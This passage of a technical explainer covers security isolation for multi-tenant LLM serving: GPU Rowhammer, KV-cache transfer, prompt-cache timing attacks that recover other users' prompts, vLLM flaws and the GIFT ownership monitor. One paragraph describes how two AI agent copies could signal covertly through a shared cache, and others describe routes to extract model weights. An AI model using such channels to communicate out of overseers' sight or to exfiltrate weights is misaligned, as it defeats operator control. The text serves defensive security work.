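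GPUThor worked on all four models of workstation GPU in the main tests, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs in separate tests were also vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Large models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards in its tests, but researchers testing HBM2 chips outside a GPU have flipped bits after about 20,000 activations. Nvidia's updated guidance, summarised by the research-computing organisation OSG (2026), recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU and using data-centre products where security matters most.

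In all these cases, the attacker runs their own programs on the GPU. A user who only sends prompts can't do that without first finding another flaw. An agent that trains or tests models in a tool sandbox may well be able to, so an operator should not let the sandbox share a GPU with the serving framework. If they must share, MIG is much safer than time slicing. GPUHammer works only when the attacker's data and the victim's data are in the same memory bank, and MIG keeps them in separate banks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers give stricter advice, which is not to share a physical GPU among untrusted tenants at all.

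### When a device changes hands

Passthrough isolates a customer only while that customer has the device, and operators often reassign devices. IBM constantly moved Vela's machines between training and inference as demand changed. Before giving a GPU to the next customer, the operator has to remove everything the previous customer may have left on it.

The hypervisor first stops the old virtual machine and removes its memory from the GPU's IOMMU table, so that a late transfer can't write to main memory that now belongs to someone else. It then resets the GPU, which ends any program still running there. A reset doesn't necessarily erase the GPU's memory, so the operator must also overwrite it, along with the smaller memories inside the GPU's processors. If the GPU served a model, the leftover data could include weights and users' conversations. Researchers have recovered images and model outputs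 that previous programs left in GPU memory.

Firmware needs a separate check because it stays on the device after a reset. A customer with direct control of a GPU might find a way to replace the firmware and use the new version to spy on the next customer. The operator should confirm that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and is the expected version.

Rowhammer adds two checks to the list. AWS and Google let a customer's virtual machine switch off ECC, so the operator should make sure it is back on. The operator should also read the GPU's error records. After an uncorrectable error, an A6000 replaces the damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. Lin and colleagues used up a bank's spares in 18 hours, and further errors in that bank were then repeatable, even after resets and reboots. An attacker could use up the spares, return the GPU, and know exactly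 where its next user is vulnerable.

### What virtualisation costs

In IBM's first tests of virtual machines on Vela, both AI workloads and the network performed poorly. After engineers adjusted settings at every level, network performance improved by a factor of two to ten. On a machine with eight A100s, one translation model then trained at 147,000 words per second without a virtual machine and 140,000 inside one, or about 5% slower. Other workloads slowed by 0% to 5%.

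These figures date from 2024 and come from a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Later measurements mostly concern dividing the device. Martín and colleagues assigned a whole A100 to a single MIG instance and found its throughput only slightly lower than with MIG off. Feng and colleagues report a loss of less than 1% for vNPU. So virtualisation need not slow an accelerator much, and ECC can slow it more.

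Stronger isolation can also be faster. Nvidia's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* compares MIG with time slicing, which isolates workloads less, for sharing an A100 between speech models. MIG handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU. Time slicing handled about 0.76, partly because switching between programs takes time.

### Large models do not fit in a slice

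A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. The smallest MIG instance on an 80 GB A100 has 10 GB, so the model doesn't fit. An operator can't spread the model over seven instances either, because MIG on the A100 doesn't support NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model leave only 10 GB of a whole 80 GB GPU for everything else, including the KV cache for every user's conversation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 140 GB and need at least two GPUs. A slice suits a small model better, such as a speech recogniser or a content filter. A model with eight billion parameters, at one byte each, would leave 2 GB free in the smallest instance, which has 10 GB.

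For a large model, the smallest useful unit is often a whole server. A Vela server has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, and passthrough can give all of them to one virtual machine. The 405-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 810 GB, so it has to run on two servers. Vela's GPUs can read the memory of GPUs in other servers through their network cards, without involving either operating system. The isolation boundary therefore has to enclose both servers and the network between them, which in practice may mean the whole rack. The GPUs need access to one another's data to run the model, so an intruder who controls one may be able to reach the weights on the others.

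## Pooling accelerators, memory and caches

A server has a fixed mix of processors, memory and accelerators, and few jobs need exactly that mix. This mismatch wastes resources, as Pemberton (2022) describes in *The Serverless Datacenter*. One server may have idle GPUs but no free memory while its neighbour has free memory but no GPUs, so a job that needs both can't run on either. Other jobs hold resources they use only part of the time. In a workload trace that Google released in 2019, average use of CPUs and memory rarely exceeded 60%.

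Operators pool the accelerators or memory of many servers so that any job can use them over a network. Pooling physically separates the parts of a deployment, so an intruder who breaks into one machine may find less there. But a pool needs a controller to allocate resources, and often a store that many machines read and write. Both create paths between machines that previously had no connection.

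### Forwarding GPU calls to another machine

A program normally uses a GPU by calling functions in a library (CUDA on Nvidia hardware). A forwarding system replaces this library with a stub that has the same functions but sends each call over the network to a server with a GPU. Software on that server runs the call on the GPU and returns the result. The program needs no changes and can run on a machine without a GPU.

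Cloudflare (2025) uses a stub library within a single machine on Omni, its platform for running AI models. The stub intercepts requests for GPU memory and meets them with a combination of GPU and CPU memory. It also reports less free memory than the GPU has, so that no model takes too much. A forwarding stub intercepts calls in the same way but sends them elsewhere.

Calling an accelerator over a network adds delay. If a model makes 500 calls for each token and every call waits 100 microseconds for a reply, the network adds 50 milliseconds per token. Forwarding systems therefore send calls in batches and avoid waiting for replies they don't need. Slow links also reduce speed when several accelerators run one model together. In *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on eight chips. They processed a 32,000-token prompt in 3.1 seconds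 over fast links and 8.2 seconds over links as slow as an ordinary network connection.

The forwarding server receives everything the application would have given its own GPU, including weights, prompts and the programs to run. It must also check that each client uses only its own GPU memory. If one process on the server handles all clients, the GPU driver treats them as a single user. A client could then request data at another client's address, and the server would fetch it, acting as a confused deputy. Giving each client a separate process restores the driver's separation of address spaces.

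Forwarding has one clear security benefit. Code in a tool sandbox no longer directly accesses a GPU driver in its host's kernel, so a driver flaw exposes the GPU server instead of the sandbox's host. This helps only if the GPU server holds nothing valuable. Before another client uses the device, the operator has to clear the GPU's memory and the buffers in CPU memory through which the forwarding software copied the data.

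### Several models on one set of GPUs

A company that offers many models can waste capacity on the unpopular ones. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 models on Alibaba Cloud and found that the least-used 94% received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

Keeping several models in one GPU's memory helps only a little, because an 80 GB GPU holds at most two models of 14 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. The alternative is to load weights on demand, but if a GPU can change models only between requests, the operator needs roughly one GPU for each busy model. If each of *M* models receives λ requests per second and takes *T* seconds to answer one, the expected number of busy models is *M*(1 − e^(−λ*T*)). With 100 models, one request per model every 27 seconds and answers that take 17 seconds, a little over 46 models are busy at any time.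 Each GPU therefore serves only about two models, even though the whole service gets fewer than four requests per second.

Aegaeon can switch a GPU to another model in the middle of an answer. It moves the unfinished conversation's KV cache to CPU memory, loads the other model's weights, generates some tokens, and later switches back. One GPU can serve up to seven models this way. In a trial deployment of more than three months at Alibaba Cloud, Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs needed for tens of models from 1,192 to 213. Cloudflare reports running 13 models on one GPU and allocating about four times as much memory as the GPU has.

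The scheduler becomes a much better target for attackers than the software on a dedicated server. Omni's scheduler usually holds each request in its own memory while it applies a prompt template or handles tool calls, so it can read what users write. It also downloads weights and starts the process for each model. An intruder who controlled the scheduler could probably reach every model on the machine. Omni gives each model its own process and its own view of the file system. This is reasonable when Cloudflare chooses the models, but it would be a weak boundary between customers who supplied their own code, because they would share a kernel and a GPU driver.

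Aegaeon cut the overhead of changing models by 97%, partly by keeping parts of the serving software running instead of restarting them. Such a system must still overwrite GPU memory between models, as an operator does between customers. Fast switching makes it tempting to skip this step, but overwriting takes much less time than loading a model. An H100 GPU's memory has a bandwidth of up to 3,350 GB per second, so clearing all 80 GB takes at least 24 milliseconds. Alibaba's average model, at 25.1 GB, takes about 800 milliseconds to load over a 32 GB/s connection.

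Operators also pool identical copies of one model. A load balancer that spreads requests evenly leaves every copy partly idle when traffic is light. *PackServe* (2026) describes a scheduler that instead fills some copies so that the operator can release others. On a production cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs serving a model with about 700 billion parameters, the scheduler reduced the average number of copies by 34.7%, but users waited 66.4% longer on average for the first token of an answer. Each remaining copy handled 2.3 times as many requests at once, so a bug that mixed up conversations within a copy would affect more people. *SageServe* (2025) saves capacity by forecasting demand, and used 25% fewer GPU hours on a week-long production trace of over 10 million requests.

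### Separate machines for prompts and answers

Processing a prompt, known as prefill, takes a lot of arithmetic because the model works on all the tokens together. Generating the answer, known as decoding, produces one token at a time and spends most of its time reading memory. Many operators run the two stages on different machines to choose hardware for each and to keep long prompts from interrupting other people's answers. The prefill machine must then send the KV cache to the decoding machine.

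The size of that transfer depends on the shape of the model. Each layer has several key-value heads, and for every token each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) uses the standard formula, which for one token is:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per value needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, of key-value cache per token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore produces about 3.3 GB of cache. The text is only about 40 KB, at four characters per token.

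Any layer that encrypts, copies or inspects the cache has to process those 3.3 GB while the user waits. Transferring them over a 100 Gb/s network link takes about 0.26 seconds. A program that checked 5 GB/s would add 0.66 seconds, and ten such prompts per second would require 33 GB/s of checking capacity. Checking only who owns the cache, as Shi and colleagues' GIFT does, avoids most of this work.

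Coding agents make the problem larger. Jiang and colleagues analysed 357,149 agent steps and found that the median step reused 118,656 tokens of earlier conversation and added only 875. By the formula, the reused tokens take up about 39 GB and the new ones 0.29 GB. It makes sense to leave the reused data where it is and send only the addition, but private data then stays in memory between steps. The 36 sessions open at the busiest moment would have held 3.15 TB of it.

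The transfer often uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which extends DMA across a network. The receiving machine registers a region of memory and issues a key for it. A coordinator passes the key to the sender, whose network card then writes into that region without involving the receiver's CPU. The key authorises the write, so anyone else who obtains it and can reach the machine may be able to write there too. The receiver must cancel the key before it gives the memory to another conversation, or a late transfer could overwrite that conversation's cache. Both machines must also erase their copies when they no longer need them.

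The coordinator needs a KV cache's length and destination but not its contents, which are about as sensitive as the prompt. The same text always produces essentially the same values, and each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone with a stolen cache and a copy of the weights could therefore recover the prompt one token at a time, trying possible tokens at each position until the values matched.

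Splitting the stages does little to protect the weights, because both groups of machines need them. This gives an intruder two kinds of server to attack instead of one.

### Shared stores for caches and memory

A serving framework can put a cache in a store shared by many machines instead of sending it to one particular machine. The store may combine the CPU memory of several servers with disks, and machines can fetch from it over RDMA. Any free GPU can then handle a user's next message without repeating the prefill. The store's index determines who gets which cache, so it is as sensitive as vLLM's table of cache blocks.

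Compute Express Link (CXL) is a newer connection that lets processors and accelerators read memory outside their own server almost as if it were local. *Programming Fully Disaggregated Systems* (Anneser, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to manage such memory. A single task or a group of tasks owns each region. When one task finishes, it can pass ownership to the next without copying anything, and the system frees the region when its last owner finishes. Programmers can mark data as confidential, meaning other tasks must not see it.

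In the earlier example, prefill could hand over its 3.3 GB by changing an entry in a table. This is fast, but the data never passes through a point where another component could check it, so security depends entirely on the table and the hardware that enforces it. Before assigning a region to a new owner, the system has to overwrite it and remove any copies of the old data from processors' caches and disk.

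| Form of pooling | What crosses the network | Who authorises access | What the controller can read | What to erase before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded GPU calls | GPU programs, weights, prompts, results | Forwarding server | All of it | GPU memory and the server's buffers |
| Several models per GPU | Requests, answers, weights from storage | Gateway and scheduler | Requests, and often weights | The last model's weights and KV cache, in GPU and CPU memory |
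| Separate prefill and decoding | KV caches | Coordinator, using memory keys | Requests; also caches if they pass through it | Caches on both machines; old memory keys |
| Shared store | KV caches or other memory contents | Store's index, or the manager of the CXL memory | Everything in the store, unless users' data is encrypted | Every copy in memory and on disk |

### How a shared cache reveals other people's prompts

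A cache can leak information even if it never gives anyone the wrong data. Serving frameworks reuse a cache whenever a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, so the answer starts sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that with a 2,119-token prefix, the first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. If users share a cache, someone can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether another user recently sent the same text.

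In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that seven of the 17 commercial providers they tested in September and October 2024 shared a prompt cache among all their users. They sent prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another account, and compared the delays for the second set with those for new prompts. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the results.

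*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could recover whole prompts. The attack, PromptPeek, exploited a rule in the serving framework SGLang, which gave priority to the waiting request that matched the most cached text. The attacker sends a guess at the victim's next token among many dummy requests. If the guess is right, SGLang serves it ahead of other requests and its answer comes back early. The attacker then adds the token to the known text and guesses the next one.

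In tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the user's input 99% of the time when the attacker knew the surrounding template. It recovered the template 98% of the time when the attacker knew the input, and it succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had no background knowledge. When the attacker knew a medical template, 60 requests were enough to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height.

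Current versions of vLLM make this kind of reconstruction much harder because they match text in blocks of 16 tokens. Addagada estimates that an attacker guessing an unknown block would face about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many prompts come from forms, and if only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are 100 million possibilities. An attacker can check with a single request whether the service has recently handled a particular account.

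### Why hiding the delay doesn't work

A provider might keep the shared cache and delay fast answers so that they arrive as late as slow ones. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that timing still leaks information, because the GPU finishes the cached request early and starts sooner on every request queued behind it. In one test, a 1,024-token cache match made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

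The attacker in Sun and Xiao's experiments surrounds a guess with his own requests, each asking for one token, and watches when those requests finish. Sun and Xiao measured his advantage, which is the rate at which he correctly reports that a text is cached minus the rate at which he wrongly reports it. A single attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more when they replayed real traffic patterns at up to half of the GPU's capacity. Adding random delays to every answer reduced this to 0.1 only when the average delay was 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved. The attacker must guess the exact text, and the attack becomes less reliable on a very busy server, mostly because the victim's text is no longer in the cache.

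These results weaken *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), a more selective defence. It lets users share a cache until it detects suspicious reuse, and relaxes the protection when heavy traffic hides the difference in delay. But Sun and Xiao found that at half capacity, the delay of the guess itself revealed very little about a 1,024-token text, while the requests around it still revealed almost everything. The attacker could also detect the marks that CacheSolidarity puts on suspicious blocks.

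### Separate caches and their cost

The more reliable defence is a separate cache for each user. The framework identifies a block of text by a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens and the hash of the previous block. vLLM supports adding a secret value for each user, called a salt, to the first hash, which changes all the later ones. Two users who send the same text then get different hashes and never match each other's blocks.

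The slowdown from separate caches depends on how much text users have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3–8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% for one with 70 billion. Their alternative looks for sensitive text and shares the cache for the rest. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, it missed about 3% of prompts containing secrets, such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

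Adding the salt later in the prompt could preserve much of the benefit of a shared cache, because many prompts begin with public instructions that are the same for everyone, and sharing those reveals little. Addagada estimates, by calculation rather than measurement, that a prompt with 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones would keep 93% of the benefit of a fully shared cache. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) replayed 5,713 requests and estimated that salting after the public part would raise costs by only 1.7–2.5%, which leaves little reason to share cached private text between customers.

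Salting still fails if the provider can't tell users apart. Many people reach models through relays, companies that resell access to several providers. A relay may send all its customers' requests through one account, so the provider treats them as one user and gives them one cache. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running relays with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. With a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's cached text. The attacker didn't need to measure delays, because the providers report how many tokens came from the cache. On OpenRouter, a large relay, 12 of the 28 model listings tested had the same problem. To prevent this, the relay has to pass on a separate identity for each customer, and every program between it and the cache has to preserve that identity.

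Agents raise the same issue within a single account. Two copies of a model that are meant to work independently could communicate through the cache if both can call the model's API. One could send some of the texts on an agreed list, and the other could check which are cached, reading one bit from each. A salt for each customer wouldn't stop this, since both copies work for the same customer. An operator who needs to keep them apart should use a different salt for each session and set it outside the agents' control.

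## Separating the serving software from the accelerator

A salt keeps customers' caches separate only if the serving framework applies it every time. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a running list of security flaws in vLLM, includes one that affected OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. vLLM salted the start of a conversation but dropped the salt after a tool call, so the rest of the conversation went into the cache that all customers share.

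Mistakes like this matter because the framework normally has full control of the GPU. It determines which programs the GPU runs, which memory they read and which user receives the result. An operator could instead give that control to a much smaller program and leave scheduling to the framework.

### Flaws in serving frameworks

Shi and colleagues surveyed vLLM and five other widely used pieces of AI software and found a published demonstration of an attack on each.

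| Software | Purpose | Lines of code | Publicly registered vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Serving framework | 146,000 | 31 |
| Triton Server | Nvidia's serving framework | 78,000 | 7 |
| PyTorch | Machine-learning library | 2.4 million | 18 |
| TensorFlow | Machine-learning library | 1.9 million | 439 |
| Transformers | Library of ready-made models | 615,000 | 4 |
| ONNX | Format and tools for exchanging models | 128,000 | 4 |

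The counts are a poor guide to which program is safest, because researchers may have examined some programs more closely than others. The counts also go out of date quickly. GitLab lists 37 vLLM advisories for 2026 alone, more than the total in the table, although the two lists may count advisories differently.

Some of these flaws could let someone who can only send requests run code on the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message containing a memory address. An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw, in a video decoder, to take control of the server. The developers fixed the leak in version 0.14.1, but a later GitLab advisory describes other parts of vLLM that still revealed addresses.

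Flaws also spread between frameworks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security company Oligo found nearly identical unsafe code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and other projects. In at least a few cases, one project had copied it from another.

An attacker can sometimes read conversations from the serving framework's memory without running code. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, that could let anyone who reached the server read its memory. That memory might hold access keys, other users' conversations and, if engineers had connected a coding agent to Ollama, the output of the agent's tools. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000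 servers.

Operators should install fixes promptly, but they can't expect to eliminate every flaw. Banerjee and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on verifying software of this size.

### How a GPU mixes up two users

A GPU runs the program it receives on the memory addresses it is given. To produce the next token of an answer, for example, it performs a step called attention, in which it compares numbers calculated from the current token with the keys in the KV cache and uses the result to combine the cached values. Nothing in the arithmetic identifies the user whose text produced those keys and values.

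This means the GPU could act as a confused deputy. In the demonstration with Alice and Bob described earlier, the GPU ran vLLM's ordinary attention program correctly, but on the wrong user's cache blocks. A scan for malicious GPU programs would have found none, and the traffic through a firewall would have looked like a normal answer going to a normal user.

An ordinary bug can have the same effect. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* describes a bug in a vLLM program that calculates where each row of a batch begins in GPU memory. If the calculated position was too large to store, it wrapped around to a wrong value, and the program read another user's row. One user could then receive part or all of another's result. vLLM's developers fixed the bug in version 0.27.0.

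Wiz discovered a similar weakness on the CPU side in Nvidia's Triton. Jackson (2025), in *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, explains that Triton lets users pass data through regions of shared memory. Triton didn't check whether a region belonged to the user who named it, and one of its error messages revealed the name of a private region. An attacker could combine these two flaws with a third to take over the server.

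Such bugs can be hard to find because they may appear only when several requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sends a server many valid requests while varying their timing and combination. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and the developers have confirmed 10.

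One of the findings is disputed. When a particular kind of request ran beside a maths question, the question sometimes got a fluent but wrong answer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to corrupted cache data. The entry for *CVE-2026-7141* in OSV, another vulnerability database, records a different explanation. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, which changes how the GPU rounds numbers and can change the answer. Zhao and colleagues did find that a normal request running alongside caused no such errors, but the wrong answer stayed exactly the same when they replaced the attacker's text with something unrelated. The attacker's words were therefore unlikely to be leaking into the answer, which seems compatible with the rounding explanation. The wrapped number in vLLM is much clearer evidence that one user's data can reach another user.

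### Giving the GPU to a small monitor

GIFT, a system by Shi and colleagues, separates control of the computation from access to the data. The framework still decides what runs and when, but only a small trusted program called the monitor can operate the GPUs. The two run in separate virtual machines, and the framework has to send its requests to the monitor.

The monitor has 5,600 lines of code and provides 32 functions to the framework, such as allocating GPU memory or starting a program. Adapting vLLM and a second framework, DistServe, required changing fewer than 120 lines in each. The framework's developers can therefore keep changing their scheduling code without anyone having to re-examine the monitor.

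When the service starts, the monitor registers the GPU programs that the model needs and will refuse to run any others. It loads the weights into GPU memory and labels them as parameters. It also stores a secret encryption key for each user. A batch containing one request from Alice and one from Bob then goes through these steps:

1. Alice's device turns her prompt into tokens and encrypts each token with her key. Bob's device does the same with his. The devices add a random number to each token before encrypting it, so that a repeated word doesn't produce a repeated pattern.
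2. The framework receives the encrypted tokens, puts the two requests in one batch and assigns cache blocks to each. It can count the tokens, split a long prompt or add new tokens to the end, all without reading them.
3. The framework asks the monitor to start the computation and specifies which tokens are Alice's and which are Bob's.
4. The monitor decrypts the tokens with the corresponding keys, copies them to the GPU and records who owns each piece of memory.
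5. The framework requests each further GPU program in turn. Before starting one, the monitor checks that it won't combine Alice's data with Bob's, and records who will own the results.
6. The monitor encrypts Alice's new token with her key and Bob's with his, and returns both to the framework. The framework adds them to the two conversations and starts the next round. A special encrypted token tells it when an answer is complete.

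Suppose an intruder takes over the framework and repeats the trick with the cache blocks. At step 5, the monitor detects that Bob's request would read Alice's blocks and doesn't start the program. If the intruder falsely claims at step 3 that Alice's tokens are Bob's, the monitor decrypts them with the wrong key and gets nonsense. If he copies Alice's data through several places in GPU memory before sending it out, the record of ownership follows the data, so the monitor still encrypts it with Alice's key and Bob can't read it.

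### Tracking who owns the data

Programmers have long tracked private data by labeling each piece and updating the labels whenever the computer processes the data. An earlier system that did this on GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower, which is too slow for a commercial AI service.

GIFT saves most of this work by labelling whole segments of memory. In a batch, each row of a table normally belongs to one user, so one label per row is enough. Shi and colleagues give the example of a GPU program that adds the same list of weights to every row and replaces negative results with zero. For *B* rows of *H* numbers, the two methods need:

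- Labelling every number: 7 × *B* × *H* operations
- Labelling every row: 2 × *B* + 1 operations

With two users and 5,120 numbers in each row, that is 71,680 operations compared with five. The monitor checks once that the added list consists of weights. It then reads the owner of each input row and records the same owner for the matching output row.

GIFT's developers write a rule in advance for each family of GPU programs, and the five operations are an example of one. An engineer first draws a diagram of where the program's data goes and helps translate the program into ordinary C++. A tool called KLEE then analyses the translation for many possible inputs at once and checks that data goes only where the diagram shows. At run time, the rule checks that the memory regions have the expected shapes and don't overlap unexpectedly. It also checks that all the private inputs to each result have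 the same owner.

The monitor does this checking on the CPU before it starts each GPU program. The GPU is usually still running earlier programs, so it rarely has to wait for the checks. But overlapping operations can mix users' data. If the GPU were reading Alice's cache while a background transfer replaced it with Bob's, the result would contain Bob's data under Alice's label. The monitor prevents this by requiring one operation to finish before a conflicting one starts.

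The rule that every piece of private data has one owner also limits caching. If Alice's request produces cache blocks for a public set of instructions, those blocks still belong to Alice, and Bob's request can't use them. Sharing them would require an extra label for public text and a trustworthy way to decide which text should get it.

### GIFT-CC and the overheads

GIFT trusts the operating system and the hypervisor. GIFT-CC, a version for users who don't trust the company running the machines, puts the monitor and the GPUs under confidential computing. Users' devices verify this by attestation before they send anything. The framework stays outside the protected area.

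Shi and colleagues tested GIFT on a server with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs and GIFT-CC on a server with one H100. They ran Qwen2.5 models on vLLM and OPT models on DistServe. The models had 13 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were chat, programming and summarisation. The table gives the largest loss of throughput in the main tests.

| System | Compared with | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
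| GIFT | The unprotected framework | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC | The unprotected framework | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC | The same framework under confidential computing | 1.7% | 2.4% |

An operator with 100 fully loaded servers would therefore need about four more to run vLLM with GIFT. For a given limit on delay, GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could accept by up to 5%, and GIFT-CC by up to 7%.

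GIFT-CC lost the most throughput, up to 10.7%, with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Most of this loss came from confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU. Compared with a framework already running under confidential computing, GIFT-CC lost at most 2.1%.

These overheads are low partly because the monitor keeps displaced cache data in its own memory. When it had to encrypt that data and give it to the framework, GIFT lost 11% of throughput in one test, compared with 1.9% otherwise. The overhead may therefore be higher for a service that moves large caches between servers, which the experiments didn't cover. GIFT-CC ran only on a single GPU, so there are no measurements for the largest models or for several GPUs.

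Larger models shouldn't be a problem for the ownership checks themselves, because the amount of checking stays the same as the weights grow, while the GPU's own work increases. Longer conversations require more checking, because the monitor has to look up every cache block that attention reads, but in the tests the checking still grew more slowly than the computation.

### Attacks that GIFT does not stop

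Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, denial of service and the integrity of results. The monitor can't hide how long a request takes, and the framework can still count the tokens in each prompt and answer. An intruder might learn something from the timing or the token counts.

A client can deny service to other users without breaking into the server. Zhao and colleagues had one client repeatedly send vLLM a valid but troublesome request, one at a time. Beforehand, other users typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During the 47 minutes the requests continued, only 16 of the other users' requests received a first token. The server reported no errors. A model's output is also untrusted input to the software that processes it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes requests that led vLLM to generate a token number outside the model's vocabulary, which crashed the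 engine for every user.

Excluding integrity is harder to accept. Shi and colleagues assume that users can detect seriously degraded or incorrect answers, but the wrong answers to the maths questions were fluent and well formatted. A hijacked framework couldn't read Alice's prompt, but it could probably leave part of it out. The model would then answer a question she hadn't asked, and if she is using an agent, that answer may be a command.

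GIFT's data isolation also depends on the registered programs behaving as their rules describe. The vLLM program with the wrapped number is supposed to copy nothing between rows, so its rule would label the last row as Bob's even if the data in it came from Alice. The monitor would then encrypt Alice's data with Bob's key and deliver it. KLEE might catch the error beforehand, but only if the translated program used numbers of the same size as the original and the analysis covered large enough batches.

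Leftover data raises a similar difficulty. GIFT blocks reads of memory that has no recorded owner, which should stop most leaks of this kind. But NVD's *CVE-2026-53923* describes a vLLM program that filled only part of its output and left old data in the rest. A rule written on the assumption that the program fills its whole output could give the old data a new label.

GIFT is also limited in practice by its assumption that the software on the CPU never needs to read the text. Scheduling doesn't require readable text, but filtering content in a gateway and looking for tool calls in an agent harness do. Software that decodes images and video has to read those too, and more than a dozen of the 2026 advisories for vLLM concern images, audio or video. An operator could move such jobs to users' devices or into the monitor's virtual machine, but each job added to the virtual machine makes the trusted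 part larger.

That part is already bigger than the monitor. In GIFT-CC it includes a cut-down Linux kernel of about a million lines, Nvidia's driver of 1.4 million lines and a supporting library of unknown size. Ordinary GIFT also relies on the hypervisor. That part still excludes the 3.6 million lines of vLLM and its dependencies, which change much more often and handle users' requests directly.

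### How far the design protects the weights

In an ordinary deployment, the framework loads the weights, so an intruder who takes it over can copy them. GIFT makes this much harder, because the monitor loads the weights and the framework can't read GPU memory. The labels also give some protection against tampering. If a program overwrote weights with a user's data, the label would change, and the monitor would no longer treat that memory as weights.

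But GIFT's rules protect users from one another, and they have to let the weights influence every answer. A language model, for example, begins by looking up each token in a table of weights and copying the row it finds into the user's data. An intruder who controlled the framework and also had an ordinary account could collect the rows by looking up one token after another. Encrypting them with the user's key wouldn't stop him, because the key would be his own.

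A monitor designed to guard weights would therefore need a stricter rule about what may leave the GPU, such as releasing only finished tokens, not intermediate results. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. Copying a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would then take at least 33 billion tokens, even if the intruder encoded the weights perfectly.

Having the monitor load the weights is also risky. Shi and colleagues broke into vLLM through a flaw in its weight-loading code, which, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-24357*, could run a program hidden in a model file. The monitor should accept only file formats that can't contain programs, or a malicious file could take over the one component that everyone trusts. The monitor can also protect only the copy of the weights that it has loaded, so anyone who can read the storage holding the original files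 can copy them from there.

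## Encrypting model weights and releasing them only to verified hardware

A model's owner can protect the stored files by encrypting them and withholding the key until a server has shown which software it is running. Someone who copies only the encrypted files can't use them. But the server must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, isn't yet practical at the scale of AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to designing protected AI services.

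The practical alternative is confidential computing, which makes the weights readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor protects the TEE from the machine's operating system, hypervisor and operators. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor also signs a report on the code inside the TEE, so the model's owner can check that code remotely before sending the decryption key.

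### From encrypted storage to a running model

Suppose an AI company runs a model with 70 GB of weights for a hospital on a cloud provider's servers. The company doesn't want the provider or the hospital to copy the weights, and the hospital doesn't want the company or the provider to read its prompts.

The company first encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted files in the provider's storage. It usually encrypts the data key too, using a second key held in a key management service, which uses keys on request without revealing them. The company should still restrict access to the encrypted files, because a thief can copy them and wait for the data key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

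The provider then starts a protected virtual machine from an image the company has approved. The image contains the program that loads and runs the model, but no secrets, because the provider can read it. The processor creates a new key for this virtual machine and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to main memory. The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine, but it can read only ciphertext from the virtual machine's memory.

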